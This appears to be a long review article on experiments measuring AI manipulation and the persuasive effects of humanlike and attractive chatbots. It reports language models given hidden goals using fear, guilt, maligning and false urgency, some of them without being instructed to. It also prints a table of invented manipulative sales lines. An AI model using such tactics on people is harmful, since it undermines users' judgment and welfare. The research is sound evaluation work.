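The effects were strongest in finance and weakest in health. Among people who initially preferred the other fund, 65 per cent changed sides after talking to the model with manipulative instructions, 62 per cent after talking to the model with only a goal, and 35 per cent after reading the cards. Actions changed less than opinions. In finance, 62 per cent staked their extra money after talking to the model with manipulative instructions, compared with 52 per cent after reading the cards.

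Much of the gap between finance and health comes from the cards. The model with manipulative instructions strengthened more people's views in health (59 per cent) than in finance (49 per cent). But the cards strengthened the views of 58 per cent of people in health and only 17 per cent in finance, so the odds ratio was near 1 for health and near 5 for finance. The low ratio for health therefore doesn't show that people are hard to manipulate about their health. The health cards looked like reviews by people who had tried the supplements, which may have been more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. Participants also found the model less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health, and Akbulut and colleagues suspect that Gemini's safeguards on health topics made its conversation duller.

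The comparisons between countries pool people who talked to the model with people who read the cards, so they don't show whether participants in India were more or less susceptible to AI. They do show that Indian participants responded differently to the exercise as a whole, differing from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, for example, Indian participants were more willing to commit money, though fewer of them strengthened their views.

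### Counting manipulative tactics

Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity by looking for eight tactics, which they chose after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. The examples below are invented and involve a robot that sells washing machine warranties.

| Tactic | What it involves | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to fear | Exaggerating a danger or making one up | "One leak and you could lose the whole house." |
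| Appeal to guilt | Making someone feel that they have acted badly, or would by doing nothing | "Your family will suffer because you wanted to save a few pounds." |
| Othering and maligning | Giving another group bad qualities or blaming it unfairly | "Independent repairers are all crooks." |
| Doubt in one's environment | Undermining trust in other people or in institutions such as the media | "You can't believe what consumer magazines tell you." |
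| Doubt in one's perception | Making someone question their own judgment or memory | "I think you've forgotten how often your last machine broke." |
| False promises | Offering a reward that is unlikely to materialise | "You're bound to get your money back." |
| Social conformity pressure | Pressing someone to follow a group's norms | "Everyone else on your street has bought one." |
| False urgency or scarcity | Inventing a deadline or a shortage | "I can only hold this price for ten minutes." |

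A language model judged whether each reply from the policy experiments contained any of these tactics. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of replies from the model given manipulative instructions and in 8.8 per cent of replies from the model given only a goal. The most common tactics were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and othering and maligning.

The 8.8 per cent figure shows that a model may manipulate people even when nobody has asked it to, but that model had been given a side to argue for. Akbulut and colleagues also generated conversations between the model and simulated users. When the model's only task was to help the user reach a decision, 1.9 per cent of its replies contained a manipulative tactic. When it had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, 22.3 per cent did. Giving a model a side may therefore be enough to produce some manipulation.

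The reliability of these percentages depends on the judge's accuracy. The judge was right on 94.8 per cent of clear examples labelled by outside experts. On a harder set, made up of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, its accuracy against human raters fell to 57.3 per cent. Experts who labelled a small sample of the hard cases also agreed little with the judge, scoring 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and they agreed even less with laypeople. Hard cases are over-represented in that set, so the judge was probably much more accurate on ordinary replies. The gap between 30.3 and 8.8 per cent is too wide for such errors to explain easily, but the exact rates depend on the judge's threshold.

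### Tactics and their effects

In the policy experiments, the model with manipulative instructions used the tactics more than three times as often as the model with only a goal. Yet the two models did not differ significantly in how many people changed sides, strengthened their views, signed a petition or donated. Across all three subjects, there was no significant difference in nine of the 12 comparisons.

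In the other three, manipulative instructions did make the model more effective. It strengthened more people's views in finance, and in health it both strengthened more views and changed more minds. Akbulut and colleagues counted tactics only in the policy experiments, where they had checked the judge's accuracy, so nobody knows how often the model manipulated people in finance or health. The evidence that frequent manipulation adds little persuasion therefore comes only from public policy, and people may be less wary of a frightening claim about a supplement than of one about high-speed rail.

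The corrected version of the paper also reports that people were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them in conversations where it maligned other groups or cast doubt on the person's environment. No tactic was significantly related to what people did.

These exploratory correlations do not show that appeals to fear and guilt backfire. People may well dislike such appeals and resist more, but the model may also have used them in response to people who were already resisting. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to control which tactic each person encountered.

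Even so, the results show why propensity and efficacy need to be measured separately. The model given only a goal used far fewer manipulative tactics than the model instructed to manipulate, but it shifted opinion on policy about as much. A developer who only counted tactics would therefore consider it much safer, while one who only measured opinion would treat the two models as equals and overlook the process harm to the people one model tried to frighten or shame.

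Efficacy is also an imperfect measure of outcome harm. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it includes changes brought about by good arguments. A participant who moved money into the steady fund after a sensible explanation of risk counts the same as one who did so in a panic. The researchers also did not assess whether people ended up with a worse choice, so it would take a further argument to show that the model's influence harmed them.

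### Other tests with human participants

Experiments with a different model gave similar results. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people in the US and the UK asked GPT-4o for advice on everyday matters, such as loneliness or whether to start investing. In some conversations the model had a hidden incentive, which could be harmful (such as making the person dependent on it) or benign. The researchers ran several automated detectors over the transcripts and compared the scores with how far each person's belief had moved.

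The detectors' scores for manipulation, lying and unfairness had almost no relationship with the size of the change, with correlations between about −0.05 and 0.04 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). A general rating of how persuasive the conversation was did slightly better, at 0.14. But Shen and colleagues counted movement in either direction, so a person who moved away from the advice counted the same as one who followed it. Their result shows that these detectors cannot predict how much a conversation will affect someone, but it leaves open whether particular tactics push people toward the model's goal.

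Shen and colleagues also asked four language models to read each conversation and predict the person's final belief. The predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46, but the typical error was about 20 points on a 100-point scale. Guessing the average change for everybody would have been nearly as accurate, because the real changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points.

One recent experiment seems to contradict these findings. In *When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026), 120 people read a language model's answers, some neutral and some with manipulative framing of low, medium or high intensity. The researchers' "behavioural vulnerability" score rose with the intensity of every kind of framing. Appeals to authority had the largest effect, with an average score of 0.58 out of 1, compared with 0.22 for neutral answers.

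The score is hard to interpret because it combines compliance with measures of trust and emotional reaction. An alarming message could raise it even if nobody acted on it. Asif and colleagues also report the correlation between intensity and vulnerability as 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another. With these problems and a small sample, the study is weak evidence that stronger manipulation changes behaviour more. Varying the intensity of one tactic at a time is still a good idea, and the DeepMind experiments did not do it.

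### Tests without human participants

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so most researchers who compare many models use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with automatic scoring. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) covers dark patterns, a term from web design for features that steer users against their own intentions. It has 660 prompts in six categories:

- brand bias, where a chatbot favours its maker's products
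- user retention, where it tries to foster a sense of friendship
- sycophancy, where it shades the truth to agree with the user
- anthropomorphism, where it presents itself as a person
- harmful generation, where it agrees to write harmful material
- sneaking, where it alters the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it

Kran and colleagues ran the prompts on 14 models, all from 2024 or earlier, and had three of those models judge all the answers, including their own. On average, 48 per cent of answers contained the dark pattern the prompt was meant to elicit. Sneaking was the most common, at 79 per cent, and sycophancy the least common, at 13 per cent. Rates for individual models ranged from 30 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

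These figures are useful for comparing models, but they do not measure how often users meet dark patterns, because the researchers wrote the prompts to provoke them. Not every category is manipulation. A chatbot that writes misinformation because a user asked for it has done something harmful without manipulating that user. Because each test consists of one prompt and one answer, the benchmark misses manipulation that builds up over a conversation. It also does not measure efficacy, because the answers are not tested on people.

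To test more than single answers, some researchers have a second model play the user. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) consists of 1,000 scenarios, including consumer advice, emotional support and life planning. GPT-4o played the user in four-turn conversations with each of 13 models, and a version of GPT-4o also scored the conversations for 15 manipulation strategies. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest scores. GPT-5.4 scored lower despite being about as capable in general, so a more capable model is not necessarily more prone to manipulate. Sycophantic feedback was among the most frequent strategies, but the DeepMind study would have missed it because flattery is not one of its eight tactics.

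Yue and colleagues found that the more a model used manipulative tactics, the less the simulated user resisted, with a correlation of −0.89. The results with real people were very different, for at least two likely reasons. Each data point is an average over 200 conversations, which hides most of the variation between individuals. The simulated users also had written profiles that specified their psychological weaknesses, and a language model may give way when it recognises a tactic because its role seems to call for it. Yue and colleagues warn that simulated users may lack the unpredictable emotions and resistance of real people.

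Simulated users can also distort measurements of propensity. In the DeepMind study, the model with manipulative instructions used manipulative tactics in 64.5 per cent of its replies to simulated users, more than twice the rate with real people. Akbulut and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in how simulated and real users behave. The researchers could also give the model harsher instructions when no real person would see the results.

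A model's rank on one manipulation test may also not carry over to another. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six recent models on 13,590 scenarios in six settings, including a sale, a debate and a negotiation. Across five of the settings, the average correlation between the models' rankings was 0.055, which is close to zero. The most manipulative model in the debate was the least manipulative in the sale.

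This disagreement is partly because the settings measure different things. In the sale, a scripted buyer asked five factual questions about a product, and the researchers measured propensity by counting misleading and false answers. In the debate, a model argued for a false claim, and the researchers measured efficacy by recording how far a panel of model jurors moved. In a third setting, the score depended on how little a model paid into a common fund, but a model can pay little without manipulating anyone. With only six models, any one correlation between rankings is also unreliable. Still, the results give good reason to distrust a single score for how manipulative a model is.

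In the sale, product quality had a larger effect on how often models misled the buyer than the size of the reward or the instructions about honesty did. A developer who tested a sales assistant only on good products could easily conclude that it was honest.

### Limits of the human experiments

Experiments on people avoid the problems of simulated users, but they have their own limits, the most basic of which is ethical. Researchers cannot let a model talk someone into losing their savings or taking a dangerous drug, so Akbulut and colleagues used small bonuses and products that did not exist. When the stakes are high, people may guard their money more carefully, or they may be easier to manipulate because they are frightened. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's own summary of the research, notes that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily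 predict behaviour in the real world. The company still uses these experiments to test its models against a capability threshold for harmful manipulation.

The DeepMind experiments also used only text, so they did not measure how much a voice or a face would add. King says the company will next investigate how audio, video and images contribute to manipulation, along with models' ability to act on a user's behalf.

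Finally, Akbulut and colleagues did not study groups, highly personalised manipulation of vulnerable people, or conversations about mental health, companionship and romance. Their participants talked once to an unfamiliar chatbot, about a subject the researchers had largely chosen. An appeal to guilt that failed in an argument about farm subsidies might work very well on someone who has confided in the same chatbot every night for a year, because they have much more to lose by damaging that relationship.

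## Humanlike names, voices and manners

Developers give chatbots names, voices and friendly manners, and many users like these features. Critics worry that they also make people easier to influence. The features make the software seem more human, which leads people to trust it more, so they comply more. On this view, a shop's robot with a warm voice would sell more warranties than one with a flat voice and the same sales talk. Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 support the first of these three effects much better than the other two.

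### Why people respond socially to machines

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University found that people follow social rules even with computers that are not designed to seem human. In one experiment, people worked with a computer and then rated its performance. They gave better ratings when they answered on the same computer than when they answered on a different one or on paper, much as people soften their criticism when speaking to someone's face. Nass and colleagues summarized such findings as "computers are social actors". They proposed that a few cues, such as using words and taking turns, trigger social habits before people think about what they are dealing with.

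In 2007, the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues proposed a theory of when people go further and anthropomorphise. They argued that people do this more when a thing looks or acts like a human, because their knowledge of humans then comes easily to mind. People also do it more when they need to understand or predict the thing, and when they lack human company. *Psychology of Robots and AI* uses much the same three headings to explain when people see minds in machines. On Epley's account, the same voice could seem human to a lonely user but mechanical to a busy one, whereas Nass's account suggests that nearly everybody would respond similarly.

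People don't treat machines entirely as they treat other people. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled 146 studies that compared how people dealt with an artificial agent and with a human who performed equally well. People took about the same risks on agents as on humans and reported similar trust, although the evidence on trust was less clear. But they shared less money with agents, felt less guilt and rated them as less competent and likeable. People may therefore be less willing to do a favour for a chatbot than for a person, but just as willing to take useful advice from it. The findings don't show that humanlike features earned the agents' trust ratings, because people may rely on a machine for other reasons, such as a reputation for accuracy.

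### Which cues make software seem human

Some humanlike cues affect how human a chatbot seems far more than others. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people, nearly all of them American, ask a chatbot for investment advice. The chatbot's eight versions combined a human photo or a picture of a computer, the name "David" or a bot number, and a friendly or procedural style. On a seven-point scale of how human the adviser seemed, the friendly style added 0.29 points, the photo added 0.20 (a borderline result), and the name added less than 0.01. The version with all three humanlike features scored only 0.57 points higher than the version with none.

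Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, also found, across ten countries, that a chatbot's manner affects how human it seems. They asked 1,100 people to chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food, then to explain what had made it seem human or not. About a third mentioned how well the conversation flowed, and nearly a quarter mentioned whether the chatbot understood their point of view. Fewer than 0.5 per cent brought up consciousness, but when asked about it directly in a questionnaire, 75 per cent rated the chatbot as at least somewhat conscious. People will readily rate a quality that had little to do with their own impression, which is a reason for caution about questionnaires in general.

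The researchers then varied the chatbot's design in an experiment with 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the US. One set of changes gave it a local first name, a human emoji, informal language and uneven reply times. Another made it warm and empathetic and had it ask friendly follow-up questions. Together, the changes raised ratings of humanness by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, and each set alone had about half that effect. They did not make people think the chatbot was more competent or intelligent.

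### Whether seeming human builds trust

Reani and colleagues measured two kinds of trust in their financial adviser. Cognitive trust is the belief that an adviser is competent and reliable, and affective trust is the feeling that it is warm and means well. None of the humanlike cues, alone or in combination, had a significant effect on either. But people who saw the adviser as more human trusted it more, with correlations of 0.39 for cognitive trust and 0.59 for affective trust.

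Reani and colleagues conclude that the cues work indirectly, by making the adviser seem human, which in turn builds trust. The correlations cannot establish this, because someone who tends to see machines as human may also tend to trust them, whatever the design. The study found no direct effect, but an experiment of this size could easily miss a small one. By a rough calculation, even if the whole correlation with affective trust were causal, the friendly style would raise that trust by only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

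More trust did not make the advice seem safer overall. People who found the adviser more human rated its recommendation as slightly riskier, while those with more cognitive trust in it saw less risk. The experiment did not require anyone to invest money, so it could not show whether people would have followed the advice.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues measured trust through behaviour. After the chat, participants played a trust game, deciding how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot, with real rewards depending on the outcome. The most and least humanlike versions received almost the same amount, with a difference of 0.002 standard deviations, and the experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 0.2 standard deviations. The humanlike design did make people write more, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust stayed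 the same because the design didn't change how competent people thought the chatbot was.

These averages may hide differences between countries. Brazilians reported more trust in the humanlike chatbot, while Japanese participants reported less when it had a humanlike design without the warm manner. These differences need further testing because the analysis was exploratory and only about 100 people in each country used each version. The study, which Google researchers ran, also avoided sensitive subjects. A chat about cooking gives people little reason to confide in a chatbot or depend on it, so humanlike design might have more effect in a conversation about debt or illness.

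The best support for the idea that seeming human can make a chatbot more persuasive comes from *Anthropomorphic AI Chatbots Increase Belief In a Sexist Stereotype Among Conservative Women* (Williams-Ceci, Minkowitz and colleagues, 2026), which reports two preregistered experiments with 2,065 people. Humanlike chatbots strengthened belief in the stereotype among conservative women, and ratings of humanness and trustworthiness statistically accounted for the effect. The evidence is limited to one belief in one part of the population, and a stronger belief does not show that people would do what a chatbot asks.

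### Whether people comply more with humanlike software

A warm voice did not noticeably change people's decisions in an experiment on self-diagnosis. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) describes how 81 people read descriptions of symptoms and chose one of three diagnoses. They then heard a recorded AI recommendation, which the researchers had set to confirm their choice in half the trials and contradict it in the rest. Each person heard an expressive voice, with audible breaths and hesitations, in one block of trials and a flat, lowered voice in the other.

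People rated the expressive voice as more human, warmer and more trustworthy. They changed their diagnosis in 45.7 per cent of trials where the AI contradicted them and in 1.2 per cent of those where it agreed. The voice made no significant difference to how often they switched, how confident they felt or how long they took. The estimate for switching was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect, but the estimate for confidence was much more precise. The "ums" in the expressive voice may have made it sound less certain and so offset some of the benefit of its warmth.

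Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested the effect of human names and faces on a panel of three AI models that gave people advice. Participants worked in Japanese, and each made 50 predictions of one kind: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed-dater wanted to see their partner again. They gave a first answer, read the panel's advice and answered again. For 88 people, the advisers had photographs, human names and a conversational tone. The comparison group was 89 people from an earlier experiment who had seen a plain panel.

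The table shows how often people who disagreed with the panel's majority switched to its answer.

| Prediction | Humanlike panel | Plain panel | Plain panel when unanimous | Plain panel when split two to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 63% | 64% | 84% | 44% |
| Reoffending | 41% | 40% | 56% | 28% |
| Dating | 52% | 45% | 63% | 35% |

None of the differences between the humanlike and plain panels was significant, and neither was any difference in accuracy. With about 30 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. People found the humanlike advisers more useful for the dating task, but the presentation did not clearly change whether they took the advice.

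Agreement among the advisers mattered much more. Tsuchiya and Baba did not control when the models agreed, so unanimous cases may have differed from split ones in other ways. But *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) reports that people felt more social pressure, and changed their opinions more, when several agents presented the same content than when one did. Tsuchiya and Baba, however, found no steady rise in reliance as they increased the panel from one adviser to five. The results may differ because the earlier experiment dealt with matters of opinion, such as violent video games, while theirs used questions with right answers. Machines can apparently exert social pressure, at least on matters of opinion, but the number of agents and their agreement may contribute more to it than humanlike names and faces.

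Warmth may make an assistant less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in the UK about a flood-protection scheme in an invented city. Participants read experts' advice to set aside money for the scheme's risks and decided whether to approve the budget. They then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts, using the same counterarguments with everyone. Some versions of the assistant were warm, with greetings, praise and emojis, some used analogies from the person's work, studies or hobbies, some did both, and some did neither. The version with neither reduced people's confidence in the experts most. Adding only warmth or only analogies weakened this effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, while the version with both was about as persuasive as the version with neither.

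The apparent backfire may have occurred because praise and personal references looked like attempts to persuade, or because the analogies added words without adding anything about the budget. It is uncertain, though, because neither warmth nor context alone had a significant effect once the researchers accounted for the length and readability of the answers.

Between 54 and 60 per cent of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, with no detectable difference between the four versions. Neither warmth nor context significantly changed trust. The assistant encouraged people to re-evaluate the budget, and Yazan and colleagues had no group that reconsidered it without an assistant, so the assistant's arguments may not have caused every reversal. But the experiment provides no evidence that an assistant needs a friendly manner to change people's decisions.

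### When trust and compliance move apart

In a charity experiment, the manner that people trusted less may have raised more money. Genç, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, had 360 people talk for three minutes to a chatbot collecting for an invented wildlife charity. The chatbot had one of eight personalities, each optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and rational or emotional in its arguments. Each participant then chose how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

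Genç and colleagues had predicted that optimistic chatbots would earn more trust and larger donations. People trusted the pessimistic chatbots less, by 0.22 points on the rating scale, and thought them less competent, but tended to give them more money. The difference in donations was only borderline significant, and attitude explained about 1 per cent of the variation, so the result does not establish that pessimism increases donations. Donations did not differ significantly across the eight personalities. The experiment does show that a chatbot's manner can lower trust without any sign of lowering compliance.

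Genç and colleagues suggest that pessimistic language may increase compliance by making people feel bad. Their data fit this poorly, because people who reported feeling better gave more. The chatbot's authority had no detectable effect on donations, but this is weak evidence about authority because, in a separate check with 193 people, only 59 per cent correctly identified whether the chatbot was being authoritative or submissive. The money was also virtual, so people may have given it away more freely than their own.

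Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) describes four experiments in which Sidney Scott-Sharoni found a sharper conflict between liking and compliance. In the first, people answered trivia questions, saw an AI agent's answers and could then change their own. The more humanlike they rated the agent, the less often they changed their answers to match it. In the second, people considered moral questions, such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges them. They liked a humanlike voice agent better but followed a robotic one more.

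The third experiment used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. People became less cooperative over time with a humanlike agent, while their cooperation with a robotic one held steady. In the fourth, a simulation of a self-driving car, people did not consistently obey either kind of agent. Georgia Tech gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so the strength of these results is hard to judge. The trivia result is a correlation between ratings and behaviour, and people who see agents as human may differ from others in ways that affect how often they change their minds.

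Scott-Sharoni attributes the pattern to automation bias, the tendency to regard machines as more objective than people. If so, a human manner could weaken a machine's influence by making it seem less like a machine. Consistent with this, Riva, Aureli and Silvestrini found in *Social influences in the digital era* that people conformed more to an AI on objective tasks but more to a human when interpreting an image, according to PsyPost's *People are more likely to conform to artificial intelligence in objective tasks* (2023). Automation bias explains the trivia experiment well but the restaurant bill less well, since the question about the bill has no objective answer.

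Perceived competence may be the simpler explanation. *Mind in the Machine* (2018) reviews earlier experiments on conformity and reports that people conformed more when a task was hard and the agent seemed good at it, and that whether the agent was a computer, a robot or a human mattered less. If so, a humanlike style would increase or reduce an agent's influence depending on whether it made the agent seem more or less capable.

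### Why trust ratings are a poor guide

A humanlike manner makes software seem somewhat more human, but its effect on trust is small and inconsistent, and there is little evidence that it makes people more compliant. But many researchers have found that people who trust an agent more are more likely to do what it asks. In the charity experiment, each additional point of trust was associated with €0.97 more in donations, even though the pessimistic chatbots, which people trusted less, did not raise less money.

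Both findings can be true because they compare different things. The first compares people with one another, and people who care about wildlife may be more likely both to trust the chatbot and to donate. The second compares randomly assigned versions of the chatbot, which is a better test of what a designer could achieve by changing its personality. Genç and colleagues also asked about trust after the donation, so some people may have decided that the chatbot was trustworthy because they had just given it money.

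A single trust score can also hide kinds of trust that work in opposite directions. In the flood experiment, people who trusted the assistant's competence more lost more confidence in the experts, while people who felt more emotional trust in it lost less. People who said they knew more about AI trusted the assistant's competence less but were more likely to follow it. Yazan and colleagues suggest that these people may have overrated their ability to judge its advice, or may have used the advice strategically without thinking highly of the assistant. In either case, their stated trust would have been a misleading measure of how much it influenced them.

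Humanlike cues might matter more if they made people believe they were talking to a human. People in these experiments generally knew they were talking to software. Zhou and colleagues describe a theory that people respond more strongly to a partner they believe is human, at least in their deliberate behaviour. Genç and colleagues cite an earlier charity experiment in which chatbots raised more money when people took them for humans. A convincing voice could therefore be more dangerous when a scam caller uses it to pass as human than when an app identifies itself as AI.

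When people know that software is artificial, a developer who relies on trust ratings could easily worry about the wrong design. In the self-diagnosis experiment, people often gave up their own diagnosis when either voice contradicted them, and the researchers had chosen which diagnoses to contradict without regard to whether they were correct. Yet the flat voice would have looked safer in trust ratings, because people trusted it less.

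## Attractive appearance

A shop could give its robot a beautiful face to sell more warranties. Psychologists have studied the advantages of good-looking people for decades, but there is much less evidence that drawn or robotic faces have the same advantages. Experiments on the subject also tend not to separate an agent's attractiveness from its apparent gender and its resemblance to the user.

### Good looks in people

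The halo effect is the tendency to assume that someone with one good quality, such as good looks, has others too. In their 1972 paper "What is beautiful is good", Karen Dion, Ellen Berscheid and Elaine Walster found that people expected attractive strangers to have better personalities and more successful lives. In Shelly Chaiken's 1979 field study of persuasion, attractive students won more agreement from their fellow students than less attractive ones did. The attractive students were also better communicators in some respects, so their looks may not have been the only cause.

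Alice Eagly and colleagues pooled the research in 1991 and found that the stereotype was weaker for integrity than for social skill. People may therefore expect a good-looking salesperson to be charming but not necessarily honest. *Brains or Beauty* (Yuksel, Collisson and Czerwinski, 2017) describes a similar limit in research on mock juries, which tend to treat attractive defendants more leniently for crimes such as robbery, but not for swindling, where good looks help the criminal. If people judge machines in the same way, a beautiful face would help a seller least when customers already suspect the seller of using it to influence them.

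### Beauty against reliability

Yuksel and colleagues then tested whether a computer agent earns more trust by being accurate or by being attractive. They analysed results from 19 people, each of whom answered four sets of 15 general-knowledge questions. People had 40 seconds per question and could use a search engine on a second screen. They gained a point for a right answer, lost one for a wrong answer, and found out immediately whether they were right.

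In each set, an agent offered suggestions on six of the questions. A reliable agent was right on five of the six, and an unreliable one on three. Each agent had either an attractive face and voice or an average face and a flat voice, and every participant worked with all four combinations. The difference in looks was modest, with people rating the attractive faces 4.8 out of 7 and the average ones 3.9.

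The researchers measured stated trust with a questionnaire and looked for signs of trust in what people did.

| Measure | Effect of reliability | Effect of attractiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust | Not significant | Higher for attractive agents |
| Perceived accuracy | Not significant | Higher for attractive agents |
| Correct suggestions accepted | More from reliable agents | Not significant (p = 0.064) |
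| Wrong suggestions accepted | Fewer from reliable agents | None detected (p = 0.867) |
| Time spent on questions with suggestions | Less with reliable agents | Less with attractive agents |

People rated the attractive, unreliable agent as more accurate than the average-looking, reliable one. Yet they accepted about as many wrong suggestions from average-looking agents as from attractive ones. This result is the most relevant to outcome harm, because people lost points when they accepted a wrong answer. They spent less time with attractive agents, which might mean that they checked the advice less, but the experiment did not measure checking directly.

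Yuksel and colleagues conclude that attractiveness is at least as important as reliability. As behavioural evidence, they report that people accepted significantly more correct suggestions from the attractive, reliable agent than from the unreliable agents, while the average-looking, reliable agent had no significant advantage over the unreliable ones. But the study had only 19 participants, so the lack of a significant difference is poor evidence that people treated the average-looking, reliable agent and the unreliable agents alike.

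The ratings have a problem too, because each participant saw the same two faces throughout, so agents with the same face gave good advice in one set and poor advice in another. The researchers told people to treat every agent as a new one, but people may still have carried over their impressions. This would make the effect of reliability on the ratings harder to detect without changing the effect of looks.

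The voices make it even harder to attribute the result to beauty. The attractive voices varied in pitch and stressed certain words, while the others kept a neutral tone. Listeners in a preliminary test found the attractive voices more human. In the self-diagnosis experiment by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, an expressive voice raised trust ratings without a face. Yuksel and colleagues later repeated their experiment with voices alone and found no differences, but they tested only four people. In the original experiment, all the participants were heterosexual and saw only agents of the opposite gender, so sexual attraction may explain some of the effect.

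### Attractive avatars and healthy food

*What is Beautiful is Good* (Hao, Aman and Zhang, 2024) used much larger samples, of 302, 354 and 549 people, but measured only what people said. Participants watched a scripted video in which an avatar that looked like either a supermodel or an ordinary person recommended healthier toppings and side dishes for a pizza. In the first experiment, people rated the supermodel as warmer (5.91 against 5.63 on a seven-point scale) and easier to relate to (5.85 against 5.49). The halo effect therefore appeared even for relatability, where the researchers had expected the ordinary avatar to score higher.

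Hao and colleagues conclude that attractive avatars encourage healthier choices, but their measure of "healthy food choice" was a questionnaire score, and nobody ordered any food. Their statistical model linked the avatar's looks to that score through ratings of how people compared themselves with the avatar and how much they aspired to be like it. People who gave high ratings on these also scored high on healthy food choice, which could happen simply because some people rate everything generously.

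The proposed mechanism is still relevant to manipulation. An avatar does not eat, so its figure is not evidence of the effects of eating salad. If people choose the salad because they hope to look like the avatar, its looks have influenced them without giving them a reason, even if the advice is good. In the third experiment, the score for comparison with the avatar rose from 5.26 to 5.99 when the avatar promoted the benefits of healthy food for skin and hair instead of for the heart and muscles. This gap was larger than the one between the supermodel and the ordinary avatar in the first experiment.

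Image generators can now produce any number of very attractive faces. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) reports that eight AI-generated faces, chosen for their attractiveness, averaged 5.75 out of 7 in ratings, while photographs of real people averaged 2.99. Adding the AI faces to candidates' profiles had mixed effects on how people judged those candidates, but people who had seen the AI faces rated real candidates lower. If the same happens with advisers, a beautiful avatar might lower people's opinion of human staff more than it raises their opinion of the avatar.

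### Tests with current models

Searches in late 2026 found no experiment that varied the attractiveness of an avatar run by a current language model, and none on physically attractive robots. The closest study, *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026), randomly assigned 576 Americans to six groups. Four groups each spoke with a different animated avatar about sustainability. The avatars resembled the actor Emma Watson, the climate activist Greta Thunberg, an ordinary woman and a beluga whale. A fifth group typed to a text chatbot, and the sixth had no conversation. Everyone chose between pairs of products in a simulated shop before and after.

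All four avatars increased the choice of sustainable products more than the text chatbot did, and they did not differ significantly from one another. If a film star's looks gave an agent a large advantage, the Emma Watson avatar should have outperformed the whale. This is only indirect evidence, because the avatars also said different things (the whale, for instance, described changes to its Arctic home). The groups averaged fewer than 100 people, so the experiment could also have been too small to detect a modest difference.

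The avatars' advantage over text also can't be attributed to their faces, because they had voices too and people talked to them aloud. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn therefore treat the face, voice and spoken conversation as a single package. The choices were also hypothetical, since nobody bought or received the products.

*Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025) describes a small experiment in which a robot run by generative AI appeared either with or without clothes. People followed its suggestions in 22 of 36 attempts at persuasion, but 36 attempts were too few to show whether its appearance made a difference.

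### Faces that look trustworthy

Looking honest and looking beautiful are different qualities in a face, but it is hard to change one without changing the other. In *Effects of Robot Facial Characteristics and Gender in Persuasive Human-Robot Interaction* (Ghazali et al., 2018), 72 adults played a game in which they mixed a drink for an alien. For each of ten choices, players could pick an ingredient themselves or pay an extra credit to let a robot pick. The robot's projected face had either upturned eyebrows and lips, which people tend to trust in humans, or downturned ones, which they tend to distrust. Players did not learn the right answers until the end, so they could not judge the robot by its results.

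Players let the robot with the trustworthy face choose 5.31 times on average, compared with 4.25 times for the other robot, a difference of borderline statistical significance. They also reported trusting it more, rating it 5.29 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.38 for the other. But reported trust correlated only weakly (0.15) with how often players asked for help. How much people liked the robot explained the face's effect on reported trust, but not its effect on requests for help. A designer therefore could not be sure that giving a robot the most likeable face would make people rely on the robot more.

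Players also rated the trustworthy face 0.53 points more attractive than a neutral face they had seen earlier, and the untrustworthy face 1.69 points less attractive. The untrustworthy face also looked angry. The results may therefore show people being put off by a scowl more than being won over by a pleasant face. No robot with a neutral face gave advice for comparison.

*The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness* (2025) provides further evidence that a robot's face can affect behaviour. Participants at the University of Sheffield sat opposite a robot that displayed eight faces in turn and decided how much to invest with each in a trust game. Differences in facial features changed both their ratings and their investments. Seeing eight faces in quick succession probably made the differences more noticeable than they would be to a customer who meets only one robot.

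### The agent's gender

An agent's apparent gender can affect people's responses whether or not they find it attractive. In *Persuasive Robotics*, Siegel, Breazeal and Norton (2009) studied this with a robot that asked visitors to a Boston museum for donations. The researchers had given each visitor five dollars to donate or keep. The robot's body stayed the same, but its recorded voice was either male or female, with one small difference in the script.

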